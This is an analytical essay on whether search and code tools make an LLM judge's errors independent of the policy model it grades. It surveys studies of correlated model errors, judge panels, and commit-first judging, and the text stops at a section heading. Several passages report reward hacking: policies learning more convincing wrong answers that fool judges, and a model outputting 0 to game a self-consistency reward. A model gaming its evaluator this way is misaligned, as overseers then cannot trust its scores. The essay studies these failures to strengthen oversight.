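# Do external tools make a consequence judge independent of the policy it evaluates?

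## What a consequence judge is and what independence would require

A consequence judge is a language model that scores the advice or actions of another model, called the policy, by predicting or checking what they lead to. Unlike an ordinary grader, which rates the text of an answer, it rates what happens next, such as whether the television that a shopper bought on a chatbot's advice has the features the shopper needed, or whether a proposed molecule would act on its target. Developers can use such judges to compare models, filter answers before anyone acts on them, and supply the reward in training, where the policy learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

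The policy and the judge each start as a base model, a network that a developer has pretrained on a large body of text and then adapts by further training or by instructions. A developer can build both from the same base model, but they will then have learned from the same data, and the judge may miss errors that the policy tends to make. Some researchers expect a tool stack to break this dependence. The tool stack is everything the judge consults outside its own weights: search engines, code interpreters, databases, simulators, and domain models, which are specialised predictors for a single field. Others reply that a language model still chooses the queries and reads the results.

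### Feedback that waits for the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Chatbots are usually rewarded with the rating a user gives at the end of a conversation, when the user can only guess how the advice will turn out and the chatbot can influence that guess. In hindsight simulation, the feedback comes only after the user has acted on the advice and a model has simulated the outcome.

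Their main test was an online shop. A shopper has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and three products to choose from. The chatbot sees a table with each product's price and eight features, but the shopper can't see the features and has to ask about them. The shopper then buys a product or leaves. Liang and colleagues scored no purchase as 0 and a product that fails the requirement as −1. They scored a suitable product as the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper and also simulated the outcomes.

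After training on immediate ratings, a chatbot based on the small model Llama-2-7B reached a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the shoppers' actual score fell to −0.71. Only a failed purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of the shoppers bought something that did not meet their requirement. When the chatbot was trained with hindsight, on feedback given after the simulated outcome, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, and the actual score rose to 0.18. A test with 200 human participants and a different small model had a similar result. After talking to the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, 64% regretted their decision, compared with 23% for the one trained with hindsight.

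Liang and colleagues argue that even the chatbot's own model can serve as the simulator. They reason that the simulator's inaccuracies leave the incentive intact as long as the simulator has no access to the conversation, because the chatbot then gains nothing by raising false hopes. When they tested this, the actual score was 0.12, close to the 0.18 with the larger simulator.

That argument about persuasion does not address errors that two copies of a model both make without it. Suppose a base model has wrongly learned that two drugs are safe together. The policy recommends the pair, and a simulator made from the same base model predicts a healthy patient, even though it had no access to the policy's advice. The shop could not expose this problem because a fixed table specified in advance whether each television had 8K resolution.

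Liang and colleagues report one failure that shows a further limit. A chatbot trained with hindsight told a shopper that the only dishwasher with adjustable racks cost $950, though another at $770 had them too. The shopper bought the expensive one, and its racks did adjust. The outcome of a purchase gives no information about the products the shopper didn't buy, so a judge given only that outcome will approve the advice.

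### Whose errors the judge has to catch

Models overlook errors in their own work that they would notice elsewhere. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compared how models respond to errors in their own output and to errors from outside. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4% and Claude 3.5 Haiku had one of 52.5% for errors they had the knowledge to catch. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026), a mathematical study of repeated checking, reports an average of 64.5% across 14 open models.

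A judge made from the policy's base model may avoid some of the blind spot, because it receives the policy's output as somebody else's text, and the models in Tsui's experiments did better under that condition. It would still miss the errors that the base model fails to recognise in anyone's text, and it would need outside information to catch them.

Measuring the problem requires a rate and a set of wrong answers over which to compute it. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that answers only "correct" or "incorrect" by two rates, the share of correct answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers the judge approves, or one minus the second rate. It can depend heavily on which wrong answers are included. A judge might approve 20% of a mixed collection of wrong answers and 60% of the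 wrong answers that one particular policy gives.

The judge's errors are independent of the policy's if the judge is no more likely to fail on a case because the policy failed on it. In practice, this means the judge's false-accept rate is no higher on the policy's wrong outputs than on comparable wrong outputs from other sources. A shared blind spot is a kind of error that the policy makes and the judge accepts more often than independence would predict.

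The definition needs the word "comparable" because a judge's false-accept rate also depends on the strength of the model being judged. Zhou and colleagues used 14 open models and GPT-4o both to write and to judge answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. As the model writing the answers became stronger, judges rejected a much smaller share of its wrong answers but accepted only slightly more of its correct ones. Problem difficulty mostly affected whether judges recognised correct answers, and had no steady effect on whether they caught wrong ones. A high false-accept rate on a strong policy's errors may mean that the judge shares the policy's blind spots, or only that strong models make plausible mistakes. Only a comparison with another model of similar strength can distinguish these explanations.

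Someone deciding whether to trust the judge's approvals can skip that comparison and look only at how often the judge approves the policy's own errors, whatever the cause. Han insists that any calibration should use those errors and no substitute. Calibration also requires a hidden check, a trusted measure of correctness that neither the policy nor the judge sees and that is used only to audit them.

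### How often two evaluators can be wrong together

Two evaluators' error rates alone only loosely limit how many errors they share. Suppose two evaluators read the same false claims and wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies a classical result, the Fréchet bounds, to the share that both accept. That share cannot exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, since the better evaluator cannot share more errors than it makes. It also cannot fall below p₁ + p₂ − 1, or below zero if that value is negative.

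Between these limits the correlation r between their errors decides:

shared error = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two evaluators wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of the false claims. If their errors are correlated, that share can rise to 5% without any change in either evaluator's accuracy. At a modest correlation of r = 0.3, the formula gives about 2.5%. At r = 0.69, the share reaches its 5% maximum, and the weaker evaluator accepts every false claim that the better one accepts.

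The formula also shows why using a judge from a different model family may barely reduce shared error. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families by reading verdicts out of their internal activations. With one of two reading methods, pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of the false claims. With the other method, shared error rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. About half of the shared error came from p₁p₂, which depends only on accuracy, so if the judge from another family is less accurate, its extra errors can cancel the benefit of lower correlation.

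Gorbett and colleagues tested two models that judge fixed claims, whereas a consequence judge reads what the policy itself has written. They note that errors may correlate more strongly in that case.

### What researchers have measured without tools

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

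Sharing a developer raised the agreement between two models by about seven percentage points on the larger leaderboard, and sharing an architecture raised it by about eight. Pairs that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key. This judge marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had given the same answer, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

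Raw agreement has a weakness as a measure: two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

To calculate the observed agreement, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each answer option, add up the products for each question, and average the totals over all questions. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. If two models each give the right option a probability of 80% on questions with four options, the expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. If their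 observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is 0.28. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and a higher value means their mistakes are more alike.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. Accuracy explains part of this, since a capable judge resembles other capable models, but partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. In one example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rated Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, correct on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B correct on 67%, though on the multiple-choice versions Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. These results are correlational. Proving that similarity causes the higher scores would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it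 worse, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem. They also found, across 130 models, that mistakes become more alike as capability rises.

Adding judges helps less than one would hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items on which 100 people had each decided whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts that figure into a number of independent votes, where n is the number of judges and r the average correlation:

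effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, so judges with this correlation never amount to more than about 2.6 independent votes, however many there are. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. By the same formula, a policy and a single judge with this correlation amount to 1.44 votes, so the judge adds less than half a vote to the policy's own.

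Two of Kohli's checks suggest that easy remedies would do little to make the judges more independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.456. Judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. Item difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would achieve, or about 14% when difficulty was divided more finely. People also disagree on many of these items, but ten human labels per item were equivalent to 5.8 effective votes.

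All these judges are from 2025 or earlier. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares newer judges of two designs. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning, whereas ordinary language models reason first. On the most confident errors of Jev, a decision model, 96% of the verdicts from three language models repeated the same wrong answer, where independent errors would give about 50%. For Perplexity's Decider, a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Some of this overlap may come from the human ratings used as the reference, because most of the judges scored lower than the human raters, who may have followed rating habits that weren't in the written instructions. Even so, the difference in design did not make the judges independent.

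### A worked example with 1,000 recommendations

Suppose, to illustrate what a tool can add, that a policy makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. A judge with independent errors and a false-accept rate of 20% approves 20 of the wrong recommendations. A judge that shares the policy's blind spots has a false-accept rate of 60% and approves 60. If both judges also approve all 900 good recommendations, 2.2% of the independent judge's approvals are wrong, compared with 6.3% of the other judge's.

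Now suppose the second judge gets a tool. The tool's coverage is the share of the judge's otherwise missed errors that the tool could expose. If coverage is 50%, the tool could expose 30 of the 60. The judge also has to ask the right question, read the answer correctly, and act on it. If it does all three for 80% of those 30 errors, it catches 24 more errors and passes the other 36.

errors that remain = 60 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 36

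This is a real gain, but it still leaves nearly twice as many errors as the independent judge would pass. Perfect use of the same tool would leave 30 errors. At the 80% rate of use, the tool would need 83% coverage to reduce the errors to 20.

Computing coverage over all of the policy's errors can overstate the tool's value, because the tool doesn't help the judge with errors it would have rejected anyway. Suppose the tool could settle the 40 errors that the judge catches unaided, as well as 30 of the 60 that it misses. A developer might then report 70% coverage, since the tool could settle 70 of the policy's 100 errors, but coverage of the errors the judge misses would still be 50%.

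The 80% rate of proper use may also be too high for cases in a shared blind spot if it was measured on all cases. A judge is most likely to skip a search, or search carelessly, when a recommendation already looks right to it, as recommendations in a shared blind spot do. If the rate were 40% on the 60 missed errors, the judge would still pass 48 of them.

### Why repeating a check stalls

A developer without a suitable tool might run the judge several times and approve only what passes every time. This would work very well if the runs were independent, since an error with a 37% chance of passing one check would have less than a 1% chance of passing five. However, some errors are more likely to pass than others. Suppose the judge always accepts 10% of the policy's errors and accepts each of the others 30% of the time. The share that survives k checks is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3ᵏ.

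| Checks | Errors that survive | Survivors if every error had a 37% chance each time | Share of actual survivors that the judge always accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 27% |
| 2 | 18% | 14% | 55% |
| 3 | 12% | 5% | 80% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 0.7% | 98% |

After one check, the two assumptions give the same result. After five, their results differ by a factor of almost 15, because the early checks remove the easy errors and almost all the errors that remain are ones the judge cannot detect. Han proves that if a share s of the errors always passes, no number of repetitions can improve the odds that an approved answer is correct by more than a factor of 1/s. In the example, the limit is a factor of ten. With 900 good recommendations and 100 bad ones, the odds can rise from 9 to 1 to at most 90 to 1, so about 1.1% of the approved recommendations remain wrong however often the judge repeats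 its check.

Repeating the check can also do harm, because real judges reject some good answers. In one of Han's numerical cases, half of the answers are correct initially. The share of correct answers among those approved rises to 79% after five checks, then falls to 62% after twenty, because the checks have eliminated so many good answers that the undetectable bad ones make up a larger share of what remains.

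Han tested this theory only on synthetic data and made the simplifying assumption that every check has the same chance of approving a given answer. That assumption suits repeated runs of one judge better than a mixed panel. Finding the ceiling for a real judge also takes a lot of work. Two verdicts per error are enough to estimate how strongly the checks correlate, but in Han's simulations five were too few to distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, while 50 were enough.

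### Where dependence can enter

Han advises changing the model family, the kind of input, or the source of evidence (for instance, by using tools) once checks correlate strongly, instead of adding more checks. Measurements by Kohli and by Gorbett and colleagues suggest that changing the model family would help little, so changing the source of evidence is more promising. A code interpreter returns the same result whoever submits the program, and a database entry does not change because a language model finds the opposite more plausible. If the judge bases its verdict on such a result, an error in its own weights no longer determines the verdict. Some researchers therefore describe tools as validation independent of the model.

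The opposing view grants that the tool may be independent and denies that the verdict is. Between the recommendation and the verdict stand several steps that the judge's own weights still govern, and the policy may have access to the tool too. Dependence can enter at four points, which the television shop can illustrate, this time with a real market in place of the fixed table:

1. Which question the judge puts to the tool. The chatbot has claimed that a television has 8K resolution. If the judge searches for reviews of that television and never for its resolution, the search may return nothing but accurate information and leave the false claim standing.
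2. What the tool knows. The retailer's page may carry the same wrong specification from which the base model learned it. The search then confirms the error.
3. How the judge weighs the result. The manufacturer's data sheet gives the resolution as 4K, and the judge dismisses the sheet as out of date because its own recollection favours 8K.
4. Whether the policy can reach or learn the tool. A policy with the same search engine can read the same pages before it gives its advice. A policy trained on the judge's verdicts may also drift towards claims that no page confirms or refutes, and so engage in reward hacking: it raises its score without improving the advice.

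In the worked example, badly chosen questions and badly weighed results lower the 80% rate of proper use, and gaps or errors in the tool's information lower the 50% coverage. Giving the policy access to the tool changes which of the 100 errors reach the judge. If the policy uses the same tool on its own drafts and corrects all 70 errors that the tool could settle, only 30 wrong recommendations reach the judge. That is fewer than the 36 that got through before, so users are better off. But the judge misses all 30 without the tool, and the tool can settle none of them, so the judge's false-accept rate on this policy rises to 100%.

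## Self-play on school mathematics with a judge that has no tools

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, provides a baseline from school mathematics for comparison with judges that have tools. The judge rates answers rather than predicting consequences, but each problem has a single correct number, so its mistakes are easy to count. Zhou also found a procedure that, without tools, makes the judge much harder to mislead.

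### Training on the model's own verdicts

The problems came from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school word problems. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote four answers to each of 128 problems. It then read each problem, answer and working, and gave a score without any reference answer. Zhou paired answers that the model accepted with rejected answers to the same problem, and trained the model to prefer the accepted ones. The model went through this loop twice. A hidden check compared its final answers with the correct numbers.

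Zhou deliberately kept the policy weak by switching off its reasoning mode and requiring a short structured answer. This left many wrong answers for the judge to catch.

On 1,319 test problems, the share of the policy's answers that the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the policy's accuracy stayed near 0.20. The share of wrong answers that the judge passed rose from 65% to 91%.

Since the policy and judge were the same model, training might have made the judge more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had the original judge grade answers from before and after training on a subset of 128 problems. It accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, although the number of wrong answers had hardly changed, so the policy had learned to make more convincing mistakes. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by three percentage points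 and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy did not widen.

When Google's Gemma-3-12B was both policy and judge, three of five runs showed the same inflation and two showed none.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern with a different training method, separate judges that stayed fixed during training, and policies that wrote out their solutions. In one example, a problem asks how many pictures three children drew altogether. The policy correctly works out 5, 8 and 28 but adds them up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepts the answer. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four points, while the judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge had limited that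 policy's improvement. The smaller policy showed no clear gain under either reward.

### Other judges accept the same errors

Zhou then gave the Qwen policy's answers to judges that had played no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own model) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
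| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, unanimous | 44% | 55% |

In the run most favourable to the panel, its unanimous verdict did barely better than Llama alone. Over three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training. When Zhou used the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, also rose, from 56% to 85%.

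A larger judge helps more in Wang's experiments than these figures suggest. Late in training, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 99% of the smaller policy's wrong answers. One with 7 billion from the same family accepted 47%, which still makes it a poor safeguard.

Zhou explains the panel's failure by supposing that all its members respond to the same thing, how plausible an answer looks. Let s be the plausibility of a wrong answer and qᵢ(s) the probability that judge i accepts it. Zhou assumes that this probability never falls as s rises, and that at any given s the judges decide independently. Averaged over all wrong answers, the false-accept rate of a unanimous panel of three is then

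E[q₁(s) q₂(s) q₃(s)] ≥ E[q₁(s)] × E[q₂(s)] × E[q₃(s)]

The right-hand side is the rate for a panel whose members err independently. Suppose each judge accepts implausible wrong answers 20% of the time and plausible ones 80% of the time, and half of the wrong answers are of each kind. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. If the judges erred independently, the panel would accept 12.5% of wrong answers, but it actually accepts 26% because the judges tend to accept the same ones. If training then makes every wrong answer plausible, the rate rises to 51%.

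Majority votes and average scores have the same weakness, because a panel using either will accept an answer plausible enough to convince every member. The same is true of any rule where an extra approval can never turn acceptance into rejection.

However, correlation between the judges' errors explains only part of the measured failure. Zhou counted 581 unanimous false accepts after training, and independent errors would have produced about 497, given each judge's own rate of accepting wrong answers. Most of the failure therefore came from the high individual rates, which training had raised for all three judges at once. Kohli's calculation of effective votes describes how a panel's errors overlap on a fixed set of items, but a policy in training can shift toward answers on which the errors overlap most. The argument also assumes that every judge goes by plausibility, which is not true of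 a judge that works out the answer itself.

### Answering before judging

Zhou instructed the judge to solve each problem itself and reject the policy's answer if uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. A judge that is given the policy's answer tends to reproduce it.

The remedy is to have the judge write down its own answer first and accept the policy's answer only if the two match. The false-accept rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. In a subset of 128 problems, that is about one accepted wrong answer, but a larger test supports the figure. When the judge solved all 1,319 test problems without seeing the policy's answers, it accepted 1.0% to 1.2% of the wrong ones and 97% of the correct ones.

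A short argument explains why the rate is so low. Suppose the policy's answer is wrong. The judge accepts it only if its own answer is the same, in which case the judge's answer is wrong too. So the judge cannot accept wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong itself:

false-accept rate ≤ 1 − the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong

Zhou puts the judge's accuracy at 93%, which limits the false-accept rate to 7%. A judge that supposedly solves the problem first but accepts 71.9% of wrong answers cannot be working independently of what it reads, because its own errors in solving the problem could account for at most 7%.

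Zhou also used this procedure to supply the reward in training. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The procedure stopped the policy from exploiting the judge, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

The policy must also be unable to influence the answer it is graded against. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes training that rewards a model when its answer matches the one it gives most often. After a while the reward jumped and accuracy collapsed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same for an unrelated problem about a wheel. All of its attempts agreed on 0, so it received the full reward.

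### When the judge cannot solve the problem either

Having the judge answer first keeps the policy's text from influencing the judge's answer, but it doesn't prevent errors that both models make. Zhou's experiment had few such errors because the judge could reason before answering and the policy could not. The same base model got 20% of the problems right as the policy and 93% as the judge.

The bound depends on the judge's accuracy on the problems the policy fails, which can differ greatly from its accuracy over all problems. Suppose a judge fails 7% of all problems. If the policy fails 80% of all problems, the judge can fail at most 7 in 80 of those, or about 9%. If the policy improves and fails only 10%, the judge could fail 7 in 10 of those, and the bound rises to 70%.

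The false-accept rate comes closer to the bound the more often the two models make the same mistake. If e is the judge's error rate on the problems the policy failed, and m is the share of those errors that repeat the policy's wrong answer, the false-accept rate is e × m. In Zhou's large test, the false-accept rate was 0.012 and e was 0.07, so m was about 17%.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, show why the form of the answer matters. If a judge spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options, each error matches a particular wrong answer with probability 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of possible answers. That is a third with four options and close to zero with free text. Real models do not spread their errors evenly. Kim and colleagues found average agreement of 60% on four-option questions, but some pairs agreed much more often. Two Llama models, one apparently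 built on a close relative of the other, chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports average agreement of 87% among failing models.

The table combines these agreement rates with three error rates for the judge. The first row uses Zhou's 7%, and the other two rows use illustrative rates.

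| Judge's error rate on problems the policy failed | Same wrong answer 17% of the time | 60% of the time | 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| 35% | 6% | 21% | 34% |
| 70% | 12% | 42% | 68% |

The higher agreement rates come from multiple-choice questions and would probably be lower for free-form answers. Even so, a judge built from the same base model as the policy could answer each problem itself before judging and still approve most of the policy's errors, if the two fail on the same problems.

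Zhou found that having the judge commit to its own solution first failed when the judge was weak. A model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and the judge picked the one it rated highest. The judge approved its picks more often than they worked. Committing to a solution first reduced this gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

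A much stronger judge can fail in the same way. In Gozel (2026), *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote small programs, Claude Opus 4.8 judged them, and a search kept those with the best combined score from the judge and visible tests. On a task to merge overlapping intervals, 90 and 93 of 96 programs in two runs scored highly but failed hidden tests. When the judge committed to its own solution first, no programs did. On a task to parse durations, the same step raised the number from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own program wrongly accepted malformed input, so the search favoured programs with the same fault.

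Gozel recommends asking the judge to solve the tasks beforehand and checking its answers, which costs pennies. Opus solved the interval task in one of three attempts and the duration task in none. The perfect result on intervals may have been partly luck, since it depended on the judge committing to a correct program. The study covers only four tasks, and Gozel discloses plans already under way to found a company that assesses automated evaluators, but the run records are public.

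Low accuracy makes the problem in Zhou's main experiment conspicuous. If a is the policy's accuracy, t the share of correct answers the judge accepts and f its false-accept rate, then

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − a(1 − t)

This gap can never exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. When Zhou let the policy reason, its initial accuracy on a variant of the problems was 84%, and the gap after training was only 0.09. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions where the policy began at 89%, the gap was slightly negative. But in the mathematics test the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers. At 84% accuracy, that means approving about 86 of the 160 wrong answers in every 1,000. A developer who looks only at the gap could wrongly conclude that the judge works well.

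Zhou suggests that judges that run checks with tools could extend the principle to problems they cannot solve alone. In terms of the bound, a tool would help by reducing the judge's error rate on the problems the policy fails.

### Answering first when the answer is a forecast

Zhou's remedy needs a final answer that the judge can match exactly. A consequence judge has no such answer, and it cannot forecast the results of an action without being given the action. A developer could still withhold the policy's reasons and forecast at first. For example, the developer could tell the judge that a patient will take two particular drugs, have it commit to a probability of harm, and only then show it the policy's assurance that the combination is safe. Hindsight simulation does something similar when the simulator predicts an outcome without access to the chatbot's conversation.

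Language models appear to add less to an existing forecast when they see it first. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, combined forecasts by language models with forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models. The combination could reduce the average squared error of the existing forecast by 0.00153 when the language models forecast independently and by 0.00072 when they had seen the existing forecast.

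Comparing two forecasts is harder than comparing two numbers in arithmetic. If the policy's estimate of the risk of harm is 10% and the judge's is 25%, the developer must decide whether they match. Widening the tolerance accepts more bad forecasts but rejects fewer good ones. Mistakes also coincide more easily than in free-text mathematics, because a probability can only be too high or too low. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These models came from three developers, and a policy and judge from one base model may be even more alike.

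The judge's forecast may not even be stable. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models in separate sessions for the probabilities of related stock returns. In one case a model gave two adjoining ranges probabilities of 40.0% and 38.3%, which sum to 78.3%, but gave the combined range 81.7%. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make such contradictions ten times as large. A policy's advice might therefore pass or fail because of how the developer worded the judge's question.

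The judge could instead commit to the action it would recommend, but several actions may be equally good. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested a related problem by giving a judge a correct answer written by someone else. This improved its verdicts on questions with one right answer. But on news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, giving the judge a reference summary along with the source article raised the share of correct sentences it flagged as errors from 31% to 70%. Similarly, a judge that had committed to recommending one television might reject another that is just as good.

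For open-ended outputs, Zhou proposes that the judge commit to criteria or executable tests. Criteria allow for several good answers, but models are not yet reliable at writing them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared checklists written by models with checklists that people wrote from the task alone, before seeing any answers. Judges using the models' checklists were less accurate at picking the better of two answers, with a gap of 27%. Even a good checklist only specifies what to look for. A judge committed to checking for 8K resolution still has to find out whether the television has it, and without a tool it can rely only on what its base model learned.

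## Adding web search and code execution to a judge

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave judges web search and code execution in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, a study from Apple and the University of Cambridge. They describe these tools as validation "independent of the LLM's internal knowledge and biases". The judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The researchers count how often it picks the answer they know to be better, so guessing would score 50%.

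### What a model still decides

A language model first answers set questions about each response, such as whether it might benefit from running code, and the system uses its replies to choose which tools to run. A language model then reads both responses together with the tools' results and states a preference. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge without tools gives the verdict.

| Step | What comes from outside the model | What a model still decides |
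|---|---|---|
| Choosing tools | Nothing | Whether the text contains facts, code or arithmetic worth checking |
| Checking facts | Search results | How to split the text into claims, what to search for, and whether the results support each claim |
| Checking code or mathematics | The output of programs | Which programs and tests to write, and what their output means |
| Giving the verdict | Nothing new | How much each finding should count |

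Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their fact check relies on the language model to judge the search results, and that nothing else verifies the content of the web pages. The code check has a similar weakness. It uses OpenAI's code interpreter, a service in which a model writes programs, runs them and draws a conclusion. The model that picks the winner sees only that conclusion, so it relies on another model's account of the results.

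A tool can correct an error that the judge shares with the policy only if the tool runs, so it matters how the judge decides when to use one. Findeis and colleagues base this decision on the type of text being judged, so a judge that is certain of a false claim may still look it up. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes a judge that answers from its own knowledge and searches the web only when it is unsure. This saves searches, but if the judge confidently shares the policy's error, it will approve the answer without searching.

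### Results on code, facts and mathematics

Findeis and colleagues built three sets of paired answers. For code, they paired a correct solution to each of 310 competition problems with a failed one by GPT-4. For facts, GPT-4o-mini wrote two long answers to each of 100 prompts, and the researchers inserted one to three false details into one answer in each pair. In one pair, the Leaning Tower of Pisa has eight storeys in one answer and nine in the other. For mathematics, they paired GPT-4o's wrong answer to each of 116 school problems with the correct one.

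They also used RewardMATH, an existing set of 483 problems that comes with both correct and incorrect solutions.

| Test | Source of the worse answer | Correct choices without tools | Correct choices with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition code | GPT-4 | 26–42% | about 71–72% |
| Long factual answers | Errors inserted by hand | 63% with a simple prompt, 78% with a longer one | 81% and 80% |
| School mathematics that GPT-4o failed | GPT-4o | Lower with some prompts, higher with the longer one | about 56% |
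| RewardMATH | Supplied with the set | 75% with a simple prompt, 88% with a longer one | 93% |

The longer prompt gives more detailed instructions and asks the judge to write its own answer for comparison, much as Zhou's remedy does. On the factual answers, this prompt alone raised GPT-4o's score by 15 points, while the tools raised it by 18. The 81% and 80% figures come from nearly the same runs, because Findeis and colleagues reused the tool-based steps and changed only the fallback judge, which decided about 2% of pairs. The experiment therefore compares search with a better prompt but does not show what the two would achieve together.

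Whether a test measures independence depends on where its worse answers come from. In the factual test, a person inserted the errors by hand, and there is no particular reason to expect GPT-4o to share them, so the test measures only accuracy. The school mathematics test uses the policy's own errors, as Han recommends, because the wrong answers GPT-4o judged were its own. With tools, GPT-4o did little better than guessing on this test, although the same tools brought it to 93% on RewardMATH.

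A shared blind spot would produce such a gap, but so would unusually hard or ambiguous problems, and a set built from GPT-4o's failures is likely to contain some. Two of the 116 reference answers were wrong. Wrong answers from a comparable model could have distinguished between these explanations, but the set includes none.

### Why execution helped more with code

The contrast between code and school mathematics may arise because execution tests a different thing in each. A competition problem specifies what a program must read and print, usually with examples. When the judge runs the code, it tests the solution against a specification that the judge did not supply. Faulty code may then crash or print the wrong result, even if it looked plausible.

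To check a word problem with code, the judge must first translate the problem into a program. Suppose a shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount and the problem asks for the original price, which is $50. The policy takes 20% off $40 and answers $32. A judge that misreads the problem in the same way writes 40 × 0.8, and the interpreter returns 32. The arithmetic is correct, but the judge approves the wrong answer.

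Findeis and colleagues did not test this interpretation. RewardMATH shows that mathematics as such is not the obstacle, and a judge that writes its own tests for code can build a misreading into them too. The comparison also has other weaknesses:

- The correct programs already existed and GPT-4 wrote the faulty ones, so the judges may have been reacting to style. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges favoured text resembling their own. A judge that scored 38% could reach 50% by ignoring style and guessing, so some of its rise to 72% may have nothing to do with finding bugs.
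- The sets are small, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Current models might misread fewer word problems and write better checks.

### When tools don't help or make things worse

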